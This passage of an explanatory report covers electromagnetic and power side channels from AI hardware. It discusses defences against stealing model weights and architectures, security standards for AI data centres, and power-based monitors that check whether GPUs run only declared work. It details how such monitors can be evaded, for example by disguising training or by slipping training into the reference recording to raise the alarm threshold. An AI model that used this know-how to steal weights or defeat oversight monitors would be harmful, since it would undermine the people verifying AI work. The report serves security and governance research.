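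Every 20 decibels of shielding cuts a wave's strength to a tenth and, in open air, cuts an eavesdropper's range by about the same factor. ModelSpy's 6 m range would shrink to about 60 cm with 20 decibels of shielding and to about 6 cm with 40. Ordinary metal cases provide less shielding. The metal case in van Eck's tests reduced the range from 50 m to 10 m, equivalent to about 14 decibels of shielding. Zhan and colleagues could still recognise websites from 6 m away when an AMD card was in an all-metal case.

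Shielding is weakest at its openings. A gap starts to leak badly when its length approaches half a wavelength, which is 3 cm at 5 GHz. The slots at the back of a desktop computer are longer than this, and many cases have a glass side panel that lets radio waves through. Cables can carry signals out of even a completely closed box, so they need filters, as Bell's engineers found in 1943.

Shielding does little against an attacker who can open the device. Horvath and colleagues note that shielding is harder to use because an attacker with a probe has unrestricted access to the device. The processor they attacked, a Jetson Orin Nano, has no metal cover over its silicon, so they could reach the bare chip without chemicals or drilling.

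Keeping people away from the hardware is the oldest defence and needs no change to the chip. It works against both probes and antennas, but a better antenna, such as the dish that Xiao and colleagues tried, can make up for the added distance.

Very little of this evidence comes from GPUs. Researchers have measured masking and shuffling only on FPGAs, microcontrollers and other small processors. The Wi-Fi test used a graphics card, but nobody has published a test of a shielded GPU against ModelSpy or Kraken. One defence tested on GPUs, fixing the memory clock at a single speed, made the leak worse on Nvidia cards.

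### What the official documents cover

The strictest rules on emanations apply to equipment that handles classified government information. NATO's SDIP-27 standard has three levels, which assume an eavesdropper about 1 m, 20 m or 100 m away. Companies that run AI models on commercial hardware normally don't have to meet them.

For civilian systems in the United States, the usual reference is Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its control PE-19, organisations protect their systems from information leaks through electromagnetic emanations. The control does not cover sound. NIST does not include PE-19 in its low, moderate or high baselines, the starting sets of controls for federal systems, so an organisation has to choose it separately.

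The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, current data-centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations. It proposes adding requirements for AI to an existing baseline.

NIST has begun similar work. In July 2026 it published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft analysis of threats and gaps in the security of AI data centres, and it accepted comments until 25 September. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the draft advises data centres to use end-to-end encryption, strict control of user accounts, monitoring of the text that goes into and out of models, and sometimes physical separation from other networks. These measures prevent many kinds of theft, but they don't stop servers from emitting electromagnetic radiation.

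RAND, an American research organisation, has had more influence on how AI companies discuss security. In its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for protecting weights, from SL1 to SL5. The talk *Security*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains SL1 as defence against amateurs, SL3 as defence against cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 as defence for a company that is a state's priority target. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

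Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations alongside wiretaps and attacks on networks with no outside connection.

The most detailed plan for SL5 is version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026), which adds requirements to NIST's catalogue. The SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit group behind it, wants AI companies to be able to reach this level within six months of deciding to. In its *Security Architecture*, the weights stay in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections. Buildings must follow part of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, and this part includes protection against emanations. A company would probably have to plan the shielding long before it needed SL5, because shielding a finished building takes far more work than shielding one under construction.

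RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways to attack them and sets out five further security levels. A network's architecture can be this kind of secret, so attacks like ModelSpy may matter more to this framework than to the one for weights.

Other documents are still being prepared. The agenda of a workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework for AI data-centre security by CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards. None of these standards yet requires AI companies to test their GPUs for emanations.

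### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that protects a customer's data from the company that owns the server. The GPU encrypts data on its way in and out, and the customer can check that the hardware and its software are genuine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes which threats the mode covers.

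They count software attacks and "basic physical attacks" as in scope. In these physical attacks, someone inserts a device into a connection to read its traffic. "Sophisticated physical attacks", which the paper does not define, are out of scope. Nertney (2023) had already set the same scope in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*.

The 2025 paper's section on side-channel attacks explains how the GPU restricts remote-management tools and disables a debugging port. The GPU also disables its performance counters, which programmers use to measure their software and which could reveal what a customer is running. The section does not mention radio waves, magnetic fields or sound.

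Encryption cannot remove these emanations, because the GPU has to decrypt data before calculating with it. The registers that BarraCUDA and Kraken measured would still hold the unencrypted running totals. A customer should assume that confidential computing does not protect against a probe or an antenna. This fits Nvidia's response to BarraCUDA, which advised users to prevent physical access.

The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic between GPUs, but the older Hopper servers do not encrypt it in their multi-GPU mode.

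### How emanations compare with other thefts

Copying a file is a far easier way to steal a model's weights than measuring a GPU. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each is 16 gigabytes, and someone with access to the file can copy it to an ordinary external drive in about three minutes. Nevo lists other routes to theft, including badly configured systems, less secure spare copies and people with physical access. According to the FAR.AI talk, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

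An outsider can also learn from a model by sending it questions and training a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. Developers can limit this by restricting the number of questions or adding noise to the answers, but Horvath and colleagues point out that neither defence works against someone who measures the chip.

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a real theft of an AI model through emanations. Such a theft might leave no record on the victim's computer, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened. Still, most companies should spend first on securing accounts, copies of the model and networks. Emanations become a priority when those are already secure, or when the attacker owns the device.

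### A guarded data centre

The most plausible attackers are an employee, a maintenance contractor or a foreign state that has recruited one of them. Other customers who rent part of the same GPU are also a risk.

An outsider could probably recover very little today, because a data centre's fence is usually much further from the servers than ModelSpy's range of 6 m. A contractor who hid a receiver next to a rack would have a better chance, but the signals of many GPUs would overlap there, and no published experiment has recovered a model's architecture from a working server this way.

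Weights are even harder to get. An attacker would have to place a probe near the chip and record its emissions for hours or days, and removing a heatsink would take an expensive server out of service. But a customer sharing the GPU may recognise a known model from the card's power and temperature readings.

Operators should start by controlling and recording who can reach the racks, supervising maintenance, turning off power and temperature readings for customers who share a GPU, and making the weights hard to copy over the network.

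The SL5 Task Force recommends physically limiting how much data can leave the weight enclave. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, which could leave in 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second but would take about three months at 1 megabit a second. The slower connection makes a thief much less likely to finish unnoticed, even after breaking every other defence.

Shielding the rooms makes sense for a company that expects a state to target it. Other companies would be paying to protect against an attack that nobody has demonstrated on this kind of equipment.

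### An office workstation

ModelSpy fits this setting best. The attacker might be a visitor, a cleaner or a tenant on the other side of a wall, carrying a receiver in a backpack. If the workstation has a consumer graphics card, the attacker could recover an approximate list of a network's layers and settings, but not its weights, and could perhaps tell which websites the user opens.

The company should first ask whether the architecture is secret at all, since outsiders may be able to guess it from the company's publications.

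If it is secret, the cheapest measure is to move the computer away from corridors and shared walls. Based on Zhan and colleagues' measurements of concrete, if a workstation is 4 m from a concrete wall, an attacker just behind the wall would be at or beyond ModelSpy's usual range, though a dish antenna might still pick up the signal.

Replacing a glass-sided case with a metal one should also help, though probably less than a proper shield would. Processing fewer inputs at once weakens the signal, but it wastes much of the GPU's speed. Companies with a secure server room can run their most sensitive models there and leave only screens and keyboards in the office.

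Theft of the computer is a more common danger than radio leakage. A stolen workstation contains the model's weights as well as its architecture, so encrypting the disk and locking the office should come before any work on leakage.

### A device in someone else's hands

Anyone who buys a smart camera or a robot can take it home, open it and measure it for months. The most plausible attackers are competitors, counterfeiters and researchers. Published attacks have recovered the most from devices like these, ranging from the weights of the first one or two layers on Nvidia's Jetson boards to whole networks on microcontrollers.

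The surest protection is to keep the most valuable weights off the device and run that part of the model on a server. This doesn't suit every product because it needs a network connection and slows the response. For small chips, masking and shuffling are realistic options, and manufacturers can choose between them by cost. A hardware shuffler that adds less than 3% to the chip area suits a cheap device, while masking may be worth several times the area in a chip that holds a very valuable network.

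Before sale, a manufacturer can disable functions that several of the attacks relied on, such as loading test networks or choosing the inputs. An attacker could still practise on a development board of the same type.

Some products can also limit how often they run the network. If a chip allowed only one run a second, collecting the 300,000 traces that BarraCUDA needed for an average weight on the Jetson Orin Nano would take about three and a half days. The 20 million for the hardest weights on the older Jetson Nano would take almost eight months. Such a limit could work for a doorbell but not for a robot that processes 30 images a second.

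Devices in public places add a different risk, because an attacker does not need to own them. Xiao and colleagues mention proposals to run neural networks in roadside equipment such as lamp posts, where a person with an antenna could stand a few metres away for as long as necessary. A metal enclosure is worth its cost here, since the manufacturer can design it together with the device and nobody needs to see inside. It should have filtered cables, only small openings, and a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. The enclosure protects the network's architecture from passers-by much better than it protects the weights from a thief, who could still break the seal and put a probe on the chip.

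## Using leaked signals to check what AI hardware is running

An inspector could use the same leakage to check that a company's GPUs do only the work it has declared. The inspector only needs to learn whether the signal fits the permitted work, not what a network contains. But the company controls the computers and may be trying to disguise what they are doing.

### Why an agreement on AI might need this

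From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. An international agreement might go further and restrict training while allowing inference, the use of a finished model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that rivals are doing the same.

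They describe six ways to check: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure physical signals such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. An earlier paper, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), also describes inspections of data centres and logs of what each chip has done.

A GPU can also report its own power use and temperature, but those readings reach an inspector through software that the company controls. The company could invent readings or replay those from a permitted job, as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out. Faking the current in a cable that the inspector is measuring would be much harder.

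### Telling training from inference

During inference, data passes through a network's layers in one direction. Training adds a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, then an update that changes the weights. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the GPU's power draw briefly drops, which helps distinguish training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-a-second readings from the GPU's own sensors to detect training. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate across nine Nvidia GPU models, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest disguised workloads. The method also needs hardware that stops the company being monitored from tampering with the readings.

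Gargiulo and Kulp used an outside sensor instead, a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 NVL, a data-centre GPU. They recorded 17 open language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the other, depending on the model. A separate rule based on the update's dip raised detection under that disguise to at least 98%.

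Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so a disguise their designers did not anticipate may defeat them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested recording the permitted work instead and flagging anything that looks different. The inspector then needs no examples of cheating, and the company has to make any hidden work resemble the permitted work.

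### A monitor that learns only permitted work

Kimpson tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a single-author preprint dated 24 November 2026. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 NVL, hosted by the same company that supplied Gargiulo and Kulp's card. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures changes in a cable's current through the magnetic field around it. The GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights, and the permitted work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

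Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows, described each one by 25 numbers based on its frequencies and rhythm rather than its overall strength, and trained an isolation forest on the windows of permitted work. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random. Unusual windows end up alone after only a few splits, which gives them high scores. The alarm threshold was the score that only 5% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work exceeded.

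The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Some disguises mixed training with permitted work, and others changed its timing or power use. Kimpson measured this rate on recordings made while developing the method, so the continuous test on a later day is a stricter test.

In that test, an alarm started when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when training began, probably from the previous episode, and Kimpson counted these as caught. All the episodes used the same kind of disguise.

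The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was idle for all except about 29 minutes. The monitor raised no alarm during those 29 minutes, which is too short a period to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs monitored separately would produce about 27,000 a day. Inspectors might cope by looking for alarms that occur on many GPUs at the same time, since large training runs use thousands of them, but Kimpson tested only one GPU.

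The scores for permitted and prohibited work also overlapped. Permitted windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68 and prohibited ones from 0.66 to 0.71, with the threshold at 0.629. The permitted windows that scored as high as training all came from the first seconds of a run.

An alarm means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU ran ordinary non-AI calculations. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a violation.

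### When the reference recording is wrong

The method depends on recordings of permitted work, which inspectors have to make on the company's own hardware. Kimpson tested the effect of leaving parts out of these recordings.

| What the recordings contained | Hidden training | Alarms on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted work | Caught 188 of 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Text generation only | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
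| Text generation only, but with idle time included when setting the threshold | Missed all 188 | None |

With text generation alone, the monitor is useless, but its constant alarms alert the inspector that something is wrong. The last case is more dangerous, and it can happen without anyone cheating. The forest had not been trained on idle time, so it gave idle windows high scores. Those scores raised the threshold to 0.786, above the scores of almost all training, so the monitor mostly stopped raising alarms.

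A company could cause the same failure deliberately by training in secret while the inspector records. Kimpson set the threshold from 340 windows, about 28 minutes of recording. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, raises the threshold to their level, because they make up just over 5% of the new total and fill the top 5%. With them included, the monitor no longer caught any of the hidden training that most resembled permitted work, and it raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before.

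If the recordings that the forest learns from contain AI training, the effect is similar, because the forest then treats training as normal. When training made up 7% of the windows in those recordings, the monitor missed every window of one ordinary training run.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure that no training can run during them. They should also record on several days, since a monitor whose reference came from one short session flagged 29% of text generation from other days. They should test the monitor on known training runs, including disguised ones. After the 18 windows had made the monitor miss the best-hidden run, it still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so testing only with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem.

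The alternative, a classifier trained elsewhere, also made errors on Kimpson's recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's original classifier missed the best-hidden run completely. The version trained on disguises detected it but also labelled all the permitted prompt-reading as training.

### Metering a whole data centre

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter on a building's power supply, because a sensor on every GPU would be expensive. When many GPUs train one model, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results roughly once a second. Their power use falls during each exchange, which produces a regular rhythm in the building's power use.

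The rhythm drifts because every step waits for the slowest GPU, so a search for one fixed frequency can't follow it. The team borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then finds the path through the pieces with the greatest total strength, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Training produces a strong path whose frequency changes slowly, whereas inference produces only scattered noise.

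In simulations, the tracker needed only two meter readings a second to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. A day contains 288 of these periods, so a site that trained nothing would still set off about three false alarms a day. The team therefore also combined the results over a whole day, which cut false alarms to about one site in a thousand per day.

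Only one of the eight disguises tested beat the tracker. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of the training runs that used it within a day. In a small experiment, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more computation.

All the power data came from a model of a data centre, and the team had not checked the model's inference part against real measurements. Innocent work with a regular cycle, such as processing large batches of requests, could also set off the detector. Batteries that smooth a building's power use would hide the rhythm, and a data centre might install them simply to protect the electricity grid. The inspector would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the GPUs, or on the batteries themselves.

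### How much hidden work a meter can miss

Some proposed rules limit the amount of computation, which is harder to measure than its type because the energy used by one operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an Nvidia A100 and found that a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. Hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

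Suppose a company declares work that takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The inspector has to accept any energy use up to 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the work really used 1.10, the unused allowance would pay for hidden operations equal to

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the GPU's full 16-bit capacity. The inspector also cannot know the GPU's background power to within about 41 watts, which allows another 0.26. The total is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out more hidden work than the GPU could do if it ran declared work the whole time. The hidden work would also fit into the remaining time, because the A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast, and 58% of the time at double speed is also 1.16.

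This is a worst case, and the team did not show that a real program could reach it. In a test, they hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity without using more energy than honest work might use.

The limit falls to 0.059 if the inspector can run the declared work again on trusted hardware, knows the GPU's clock speed, and can assume the hidden work resembles a real language model. There is no reliable way to check the clock speed yet. The team suggests an antenna beside the rack might work, since a chip radiates at its clock frequency.

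### Cables, adaptation and secrets

Power sensors need physical access, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor them on site all the time. An antenna outside the building is a poor substitute, because shielding against eavesdroppers would also block the signal from inspectors. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might take one sensor per data-centre AI chip, or millions of sensors in total. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Kimpson's coil missed some of the current even on one card, because a GPU also draws power through the slot that connects it to the computer.

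A determined company would study the monitor and adjust its disguise, which Kimpson did not test. The preprint also leaves out the disguise that most often fooled the earlier classifiers.

The recordings may also reveal the company's secrets. Maia and colleagues recovered networks' layers from about 47,000 readings a second at a power cable, and Kimpson's coil took about 200,000. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with about 39,000 readings a second, but slowing the recording to that rate would offer little protection because it is close to the rate Maia and colleagues used. A building-wide meter that takes two readings a second would reveal far less.

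Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple sensor design. The company could scan the devices, take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions, and keep them disconnected from the internet. Inspectors would read the data on site under the company's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. A sensor that analysed its own recordings and reported only alarms would reveal even less, but an inspector investigating an alarm would probably want to see the recording that triggered it.
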